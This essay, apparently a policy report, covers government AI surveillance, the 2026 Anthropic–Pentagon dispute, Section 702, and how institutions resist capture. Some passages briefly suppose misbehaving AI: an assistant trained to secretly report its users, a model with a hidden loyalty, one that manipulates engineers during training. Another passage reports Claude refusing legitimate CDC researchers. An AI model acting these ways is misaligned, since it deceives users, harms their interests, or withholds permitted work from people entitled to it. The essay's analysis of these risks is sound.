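Local police have made similar mistakes with face recognition. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, relied on a match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster, according to Osorio's lawsuit. Police jailed him in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and let his lawsuit go ahead (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a false match is suing police in North Dakota on similar grounds (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

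CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is a small number for a country the size of the United States, but it includes only people who managed to prove the mistake.

Under the Florence police department's own policy, a match was only a lead, according to Osorio's complaint. Sania and colleagues found the same weakness in several countries, where a rule required human judgement but the people using the system didn't exercise it. A court ruling gives officers a better reason to follow the rule, since one of them may now have to pay damages.

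People may never learn that an algorithm has affected their income, and a hearing is of little use to a claimant who can't find out why the system picked them. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, cites SyRI, a secret Dutch system that scored people's risk of welfare fraud. A Dutch court stopped it in 2020 because it violated the right to private life. The Dutch tax authority had also used nationality in a model that selected childcare benefit claims for checks. Officials wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Stopping these practices took years, even though the Netherlands has strong courts and a free press.

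AI's role in visa decisions is harder to tell. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas. The government then arrested several students and academics who had criticised Israel. When university teachers sued, an immigration official testified at trial that his analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists such critics. Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment. The officials had enough staff to go through a ready-made list, but with AI they could have compiled a much longer one of their own.

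### The Fourth Amendment after Chatrie

The main limit on government surveillance in the United States is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search, and to get one they must show a judge good reason to expect they will find evidence of a crime. But since the 1970s, courts have held that people lose this protection for most records they hand to a company. If courts applied that rule strictly, it would leave nearly everything on a phone unprotected.

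The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for long-term records of a phone's location, and broadened it in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a Virginia credit union was robbed in 2019, police got a "geofence" warrant telling Google to identify the phones that had been in an area around the building. The area included a church, according to Mother Jones' *SCOTUS just issued its biggest privacy ruling in a decade* (2026). The Court held, by six votes to three, that getting a person's location history was a search, even though Google held the data. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Carpenter* had covered days or months of movements, and *Chatrie* extended the protection to a few hours.

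Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, find two tests in the decision. The first is how sensitive the data is. The second is whether the person shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it, or merely as a result of using a service. Emails and medical logs should do well on both tests.

Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the Court didn't decide whether the Virginia warrant was valid. If judges approve searches of everybody near a crime, the new right won't protect bystanders much. The Fourth Amendment also restricts how officials acquire information more than how they use it afterwards. A government that lawfully holds tax, benefit and passport records may not need a new warrant to have AI read them together. Limits on that use have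 to come from laws passed by Congress, as in the case over SAVE's voter checks.

### Data for sale

Agencies can avoid asking for a warrant by buying the data. Many phone apps collect their users' locations and pass them to brokers, who sell them to advertisers and anyone else who pays. Government lawyers have argued that buying something on the open market isn't a search. *Chatrie* doesn't clearly defeat that argument. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the Court's objection that the police had "demand[ed] the information", but brokers sell it willingly. However, the data reveals just as much about a person when the police buy it as when they demand it.

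In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had bought phone location data without completing the required privacy assessments. One official had used the data to track co-workers. Brokers often remove names before a sale, but the owner of a phone that spends each night at one address and each working day at another is easy to identify. AI can do this for millions of phones at once. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

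### An expired law that still works

The biggest dispute over surveillance law in late 2026 is about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. Some of these targets talk to Americans, whose messages go into the same database. FBI agents can search it for an American's messages without a warrant. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) reports that FBI agents ran 7,413 of these searches in the year to November 2025, up from 5,518 the year before.

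Section 702 of FISA expired on 12 June 2026, a week after the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the House's extension. Collection has continued because a court had already approved it for another year, until 17 March 2027 (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law. By mid-November, negotiators hadn't settled whether to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

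Critics want agents to get a warrant before they search the government's existing data for information about an American. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the National Security Agency, told Congress that it would be a mistake to require a second approval to use information the government already has, especially in terrorism and espionage cases. The House compromise would require an FBI lawyer to approve each search and would punish misuse with up to five years in prison.

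All of these proposals assume that a person types in a name. But an AI system could read everything in the database and report whatever looked interesting, and this might not count as searching for an American.

Politicians' views of Section 702 seem to depend partly on who is in office. In 2024 Trump wrote "KILL FISA" and said officials had used the act illegally against him. As president in 2026, he asked Congress to renew it without changes. But senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted to renew it before the new Congress met. Privacy advocates called this a betrayal of midterm voters (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

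### Rights that bind only the state

Constitutional rights are also an argument for public control of AI. National Law Review's *Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Extends Fourth Amendment Protection to Location Data* points out that the Fourth Amendment applies to the government and not to ordinary commercial uses of data. The Constitution's guarantees of due process and equal treatment also bind only the government. A company can scan its customers' faces or close an account without a hearing unless another law forbids it. If the government owned the AI, people affected by it would have constitutional claims against the government.

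Public ownership could also make it easier to find out what a system does. Barez and colleagues complain that private suppliers use trade secrecy to hide technical details even from well-resourced oversight committees. Mobile Fortify is also hard to scrutinise because responsibility for it is divided. The Japanese company NEC supplied its technology, a different DHS agency manages the matching systems, and ICE says it doesn't own or operate the models, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Sania and colleagues found that a system divided among several organisations can escape oversight just as a centralised one can, but with one public owner a court would at least know whom to ask.

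In September 2026 a public audit found that a contractor could extract images of airline passengers' passports and driving licences from airport security machines without the government noticing (Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*). The government's deletion of the images generally worked. A private airport system with the same flaw might never have had a public audit.

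These protections work only if someone can enforce them. Osorio could sue a city detective, but since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court has made it nearly impossible to win damages from federal agents who violate the Constitution. The inspector general behind the airport audit told Congress in March that DHS was "systematically" obstructing his work, and the White House plans to cut his office, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog flags lagging mobile device security, management*. DHS disputes his account of one refusal. Its published list of AI systems contains all the required information but little about how well the immigration tools perform (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*). The argument for public ownership is therefore strongest where courts and auditors are independent, but a leader who wanted to misuse AI would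 begin by weakening them.

### Bought tools and controlled models

None of the governments in these cases needed to develop its own AI. ICE uses NEC's software, and more than 1,000 private companies supplied the Chinese police. An agency that wanted to read messages in bulk could download a public model, as DOGE did with Meta's. Osorio and the woman in Oregon needed rules about arrests and officers who followed them, and keeping the state out of AI development would not have protected either of them.

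Control of development matters more for general-purpose assistants. A developer can train its models to refuse to compile lists of protesters, or it can decline to sell them for such work. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A government that controlled the developer could remove those limits. It could also train an assistant to secretly report certain users, which would be especially intrusive if the assistant handled their email and shopping.

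Even without secret reporting, a government that ran an AI assistant would hold its users' conversations, including what they said about their illnesses, marriages and politics. *Chatrie* protects data that people entrust to a company, but it probably would not protect a secret typed into a federal website.

Congress could pass a law to keep those conversations confidential, as it has for tax returns and the census. But GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands* warns that politicians can exempt themselves from ordinary rules in an emergency. Congress did this in 1942, when it suspended the confidentiality of the census as a war measure. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC, who had answered the 1940 census under a promise of secrecy.

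## Whether private companies restrain the state

The Census Bureau was part of the government that wanted its records. People who want AI kept in private hands expect a private company to refuse government demands, and in 2026 one did. Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government tried to cut it off from federal work and every military contractor. The company kept its limits, but the department found another supplier, and two courts disagreed about how far the government could go in punishing the company.

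### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military version, Claude Gov, had looser terms than the commercial one. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

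In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

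Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

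On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to switch. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the change. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

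### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures in March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August.

Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking. To win on that ground, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The evidence for the last point came from officials themselves. Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

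The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, but Lin found that it had not proved this. The limits on Claude had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

Lin also ruled that the law Hegseth had used, section 3252 of the military code, didn't apply to Anthropic. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or maliciously add an unwanted function, and a company that openly refuses a contract term is doing neither. The government dropped Michael's claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. The company can't reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version first. Lin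 thought Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding beforehand if anybody had asked, which is one reason she found that the government had also denied the company due process.

Lin's order leaves the department free to buy from somebody else. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer wouldn't say yes or no. Some conservatives were uneasy too. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations against companies and attacking them on social media.

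### The appeals court's ruling

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but held that whether the law applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes that phrase, along with the majority's view that the department had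 "ample support" for its decision.

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a military operation.

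Both examples look weaker in Lin's account. The researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

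Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems more natural. Although "any person" is clearly broader than "adversary", the law would cover nearly every company that sells software if designing limits into a product counted as manipulating it.

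The different wording of the two laws explains much of the conflict, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. The majority found that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and that the company's public advocacy played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also held that the department's failure to give Anthropic a hearing first was harmless.

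This gap may exist partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin considered the president's and Hegseth's posts together with the designation, while the appeals court reviewed a single procurement order. Lin had the stronger evidence of the government's motive, because the officials who announced the punishment complained about the company's rhetoric in the same posts.

| Government measure | Position in late November 2026 |
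|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin barred the agencies that had acted on it from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lin struck it down, and government lawyers conceded that no law authorised it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |
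| A decision to buy from another supplier | Lawful, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch |

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. It doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians. The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

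Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the government is about democracy. Hegseth said that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

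Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Michael testified that Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for the company's approval.

Private refusals don't always protect civil liberties either. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A single businessman made that decision, and voters could not overrule him, whether or not he was right.

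The best argument for Anthropic is that refusing to sell something isn't a veto, because the government can buy from a competitor or build its own model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A developer may also know better than its customers where a model fails. Anthropic had also claimed very little control. It couldn't see what the department typed into Claude or stop a forbidden use, so its limits existed only in the contract, and it might never have found out if officials had broken them.

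In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. If that is true, Anthropic's ban on these uses would not have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do, and the dispute was about who had the right to set the limits.

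A contract that allows every lawful use of AI only weakly limits surveillance, because agencies can argue that they need no warrant to buy phone location data or to have AI read records they already hold. Such a contract would probably allow a great deal that most people would call mass surveillance.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks neither side should set the rules. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he objects that Americans' privacy now depends on "closed-door contract negotiations" and companies' whims because Congress has failed to pass adequate laws. His argument is also a good answer to Hegseth, because members of Congress are elected too, and suppliers wouldn't need to ban these uses if Congress did.

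### How much one refusal achieved

Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if courts let them all stand, at least ten times the maximum value of the disputed contract. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company because they worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's order in March limited the damage. Without it, few boards would have thought the refusal worth the losses.

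The Pentagon found a replacement within hours of the ban, when OpenAI announced its own deal. Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater". Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that they might approve of one military operation and object to another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript that Techdirt quotes. Some of those employees joined Google staff in a court brief that supported Anthropic.

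A company that refuses to supply a government is a weaker check on it than soldiers or officials who refuse an order that needs many people to carry out, because the government needs only one willing seller. Suppose that four companies could do a job and each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is about 6% (0.5⁴). If the government punishes the first company that refuses, and this halves each remaining company's chance of refusing to 25%, the chance that all four refuse falls to about 0.8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government could gain from ruining one supplier even if it never needed that supplier's product.

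In 2016, Apple refused to write software that would let the FBI into a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to unlock the phone.

Anthropic's refusal did more to inform the public than to stop the Pentagon. Because the company refused the new clause and then sued, the emails, the four-page memo and the government's changing explanations became public. If it had quietly accepted the clause, journalists would have had very little to report, and some of the 149 former judges and many security officials who filed briefs would have had nothing to object to.

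A supplier is also harder to punish when its product is hard to replace. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the NSA and NASA began using it, although Trump had said the government would never do business with the company again. But officials also have a stronger reason to take such a valuable model by force, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests.

The government had done all this without owning a share in Anthropic. Export controls gave it another source of power over the company, and in June it imposed them on Anthropic's newest models, though apparently not as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Techdirt reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had warned the government that somebody had found a way around the models' safeguards. The warning suggests that a company's shareholders may side with the state.

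### The NSA's request about encryption

In early December 2026 the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and bank payments. It wanted any further work limited to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The agency had learned of the companies' progress from the companies themselves. Axios reported that they hadn't broken commonly used encryption but thought they might be able to with enough computing power.

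The day before the request became public, the agency told operators of national security computer systems to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had volunteered, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026).

The NSA's approach was much milder than the Pentagon's in February. Nobody reported a threat or a deadline, and the companies had their own good reasons not to publish a method that criminals could use. A British security official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, though he saw no immediate danger. But when a company and the government both want secrecy, neither has much reason to expose the other.

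The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and breaks into other people's. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator into a federal encryption standard. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used product, though RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products. If the report is right, a private company helped the state for money instead of restraining it.

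Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who tried in 2015 to keep the NSA out of encryption standards, expects AI to find other hidden weaknesses. Freedom Bunker links the NSA's request to that prediction. No evidence has emerged that the agency was trying to protect a back door, and the danger from a new attack is enough to explain the request. But outsiders can't check, because only the agency and the companies know what the models found.

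The same article repeats a more important claim from Axios, that the NSA vets unreleased models far more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. Axios also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compared all this to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, AI companies usually do what the government asks without telling anyone, and Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon was an exception.

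### If the government had owned Anthropic

If the state had owned Anthropic, there would have been no contract to dispute. Hegseth could have asked the president to order its head to remove the limits, and to dismiss him if he refused. The legal protection for officials who refuse unlawful orders wouldn't have helped much, because the department was asking only for lawful uses.

As a government employee, Amodei would also have had a weaker right to complain in public. Lin's order explains that courts give the government more room to restrict speech when it acts as an employer than when it uses its power over the general public. They weigh an employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in working efficiently. Under *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision, the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If Amodei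 had published his warnings about surveillance as the head of a federal laboratory, the government could probably have fired him for it without giving him a constitutional claim.

He couldn't easily have sued on the laboratory's behalf either, since the laboratory and the Pentagon would both have answered to the president. The only record of the argument might have been a few classified memos. A federal laboratory also depends on the government for its budget, whereas Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business because it had thousands of other customers.

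Partial government ownership would have had a less certain effect. With a 5% public stake and no government board seats, Anthropic could have refused and sued just as it did. If the government had held half the votes, its directors could have raised the matter with the board before Amodei spoke publicly, and might have blocked the lawsuit.

The Pentagon obtained a capable model for any lawful use by turning to OpenAI, and it would also have had one if a state laboratory had built Claude. But because Anthropic was privately owned, the Pentagon had to find another supplier and defend its conduct in two courts. Engineers at a state laboratory could still have resigned in protest, but the government would have kept the model.

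## Whether institutions can be protected from capture

The government keeps the model when an engineer resigns from a state laboratory, so supporters of public control look to the design of institutions for protection. Congress could give the agency in charge of AI independent funding, outside auditors and leaders with fixed terms, and engineers could build models that refuse illegal orders. If these safeguards held, the country could have the safety gains without giving the next president a means to undermine elections or civil liberties.

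Whether a safeguard holds depends on who can remove it and how long that takes. One that takes two years to dismantle may outlast an election, but a president can cancel others with an email. The table assumes a US president who wants to take control and whose party holds both houses of Congress.

| Safeguard | How it works | Who could remove it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms and protection from dismissal | Officials can displease the president and keep their jobs | The president, at most agencies since June 2026 | A day |
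| Appointments split between branches | Congress and the president must agree on each member | Nobody has to, if one party controls both | A few weeks, to fill the seats |
| Independent funding | The body needs no yearly vote of Congress | Congress | About two months |
| Outside audit and published rules for model behaviour | Outsiders compare what a model does with what its developer promised | Officials who withdraw access or classify the rules | A day |
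| Several suppliers for critical systems | No single developer can put a hidden loyalty into all of them | Officials who write the contracts | Hours to months |
| Openly released weights | Anyone with the hardware can run and study a copy | Nobody, once the weights are out | A day to stop the next release |
| Ban on partisan use | Officials who use government AI for a campaign face punishment | The president, by dismissing the enforcers or ignoring them | A day |
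| AI built to refuse unlawful orders | The model declines, whoever gives the order | Anyone who can retrain the model | Days |

### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, the standard American design for an independent body was a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this design in 1935, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

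In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) recounts, and didn't accuse them of misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in July, but the Supreme Court let the firing stand while it considered the case, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her six to three and overruled the 1935 decision.

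The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president, who answers to the voters. Officials who use that power must therefore answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the test for whether an agency uses executive power, which is whether it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Issuing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies all count. Dozens of commissions do these things, and the president can probably now remove their members at will. The same would be true of an AI regulator with any real power over companies.

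The ruling took away the commissioners' protection but left the FTC its powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, suggested that Congress might never have given such bodies so much authority if it had expected presidents to control them. He added that taking the authority back might need enough votes to override a veto. Congress could repeat that mistake with AI if it gives a commission strong powers because it trusts the commission to be independent, and the courts then end that independence.

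One defence would be a clause that cancels the commission's powers if a court strikes down its members' protection from removal. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the Court left open whether the FTC's powers can survive without its removal clause. A new law should therefore settle the point in advance. The clause would keep the powers away from a hostile president, but it would also end the commission's safety work.

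### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court protected another official whom Trump had tried to fire. Lisa Cook is one of seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025 Trump announced her dismissal over allegations, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Fifteen days after Trump's announcement, a district judge ordered that she stay, and she was still in office when the Supreme Court ruled for her by five votes to four.

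The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains why Cook fared better than Slaughter. The first Congress set up a national bank that the government partly owned but whose directors answered only to private shareholders, and the majority treated the Federal Reserve as that bank's successor. An AI regulator would have no comparable predecessor. Congress can't easily solve this by putting the regulator inside the Federal Reserve, because the Court warned against giving the Federal Reserve powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (quoted in Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, 2026).

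Even Cook's protection may not last. Before firing a governor, a president has to give notice and a chance to reply, perhaps only in writing, and the Court didn't define what counts as a good enough cause. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that this leaves room for a second attempt to fire her.

The length of the terms matters too. Governors serve staggered terms of 14 years, and Cook's runs until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). With seven seats, one term ends every two years. A president who only waited for terms to end would fill two seats in four years, two short of a majority. In practice, governors often leave early, so presidents usually fill more.

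### Auditors, money and campaign rules

Four days after taking office in January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law. She didn't reinstate them, because he could give notice and fire them again 30 days later.

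Auditors who work for Congress are harder for a president to remove. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves for 15 years, and a president acting alone can't dismiss that person. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress could appoint an AI auditor whom the president can't fire, as long as the auditor only investigates and reports. That auditor couldn't halt a training run, and would still need officials to hand over the model, its training data and its standing instructions. Published rules for a model's behaviour would help with a public chatbot, since anyone can test its answers against them, but would do little for a model that only the White House uses.

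Independent funding protects an agency from yearly budget fights, but not from a Congress that wants to close it. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported local radio and television stations, two years in advance, partly so that politicians couldn't punish it for a programme they disliked. On 3 June 2025 Trump asked Congress to take the money back. The Senate passed the bill by a simple majority, Trump signed it on 24 July, and the corporation shut down. The same month, Congress also cut the amount that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may draw from the Federal Reserve, from 12% of the Fed's operating expenses to 6.5%.

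A ban on partisan use of government AI would resemble the Hatch Act, which stops most federal employees from campaigning at work. In 2019 the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the act, recommended that Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, and he refused. In February 2025 Trump fired the head of that office, Hampton Dellinger, whose job was protected by a statute with the same wording as Slaughter's. An appeals court let the dismissal take effect less than a month later. The Hatch Act still applies to ordinary civil servants, but they are not the people most likely to use a government model for campaigning.

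### Central banks and broadcasters abroad

The law is often a poor guide to how independent an institution is in practice. In a 1992 paper, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks in 72 countries. In rich countries, inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear link to inflation, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed often.

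Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He fired the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after a large rise in interest rates, and the lira fell by as much as 15% when markets opened. Erdoğan didn't reverse the decision despite this immediate public warning from investors, and inflation later passed 85%. The public wouldn't get a similar warning if a president replaced the people who decide how a chatbot describes him.

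Poland's Law and Justice party took over the public broadcaster less than two months after forming a government in November 2015. Parliament ended the managers' terms and let a minister choose their replacements, and by early January a former politician from the party was in charge. At the end of 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal found parts of the change unconstitutional, but by then the party had given the power to appoint managers to a new media council that it dominated.

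Reversing the capture was nearly as awkward, because fixed terms protect whoever holds the seats, including people who captured them. When the party lost power in 2023, the council's members had terms that ran until 2028. The new government used company law to bypass the council, dismissed the managers and took a news channel off the air. Some human rights lawyers who had criticised the old management doubted that this was legal.

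British ministers have power over the BBC. They choose its chair and four of the other 13 board members, set the licence fee that pays for it, and renew its charter about once a decade. When the present charter expires at the end of 2027, a hostile government could weaken the BBC without breaking any rule. The BBC has kept much of its independence anyway, perhaps because each party expects to be in opposition again and doesn't want its rivals to inherit a broadcaster that the government controls. An AI system that could keep a party in office indefinitely would weaken that motive.

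### A safety plan for a single national project

A centralised project is the hardest case because it has no rival developer to expose its mistakes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out safeguards for such a project without recommending that anybody build one. Much of the plan aims to get bad news from engineers to people with the power to act on it.

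If an engineer sees a model behaving dangerously during training, the plan works like this:

1. The engineer, however junior, tells a designated colleague to halt the training run. That colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the compliance and risk teams.
3. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
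4. The board decides whether training can resume. The technical team must first present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

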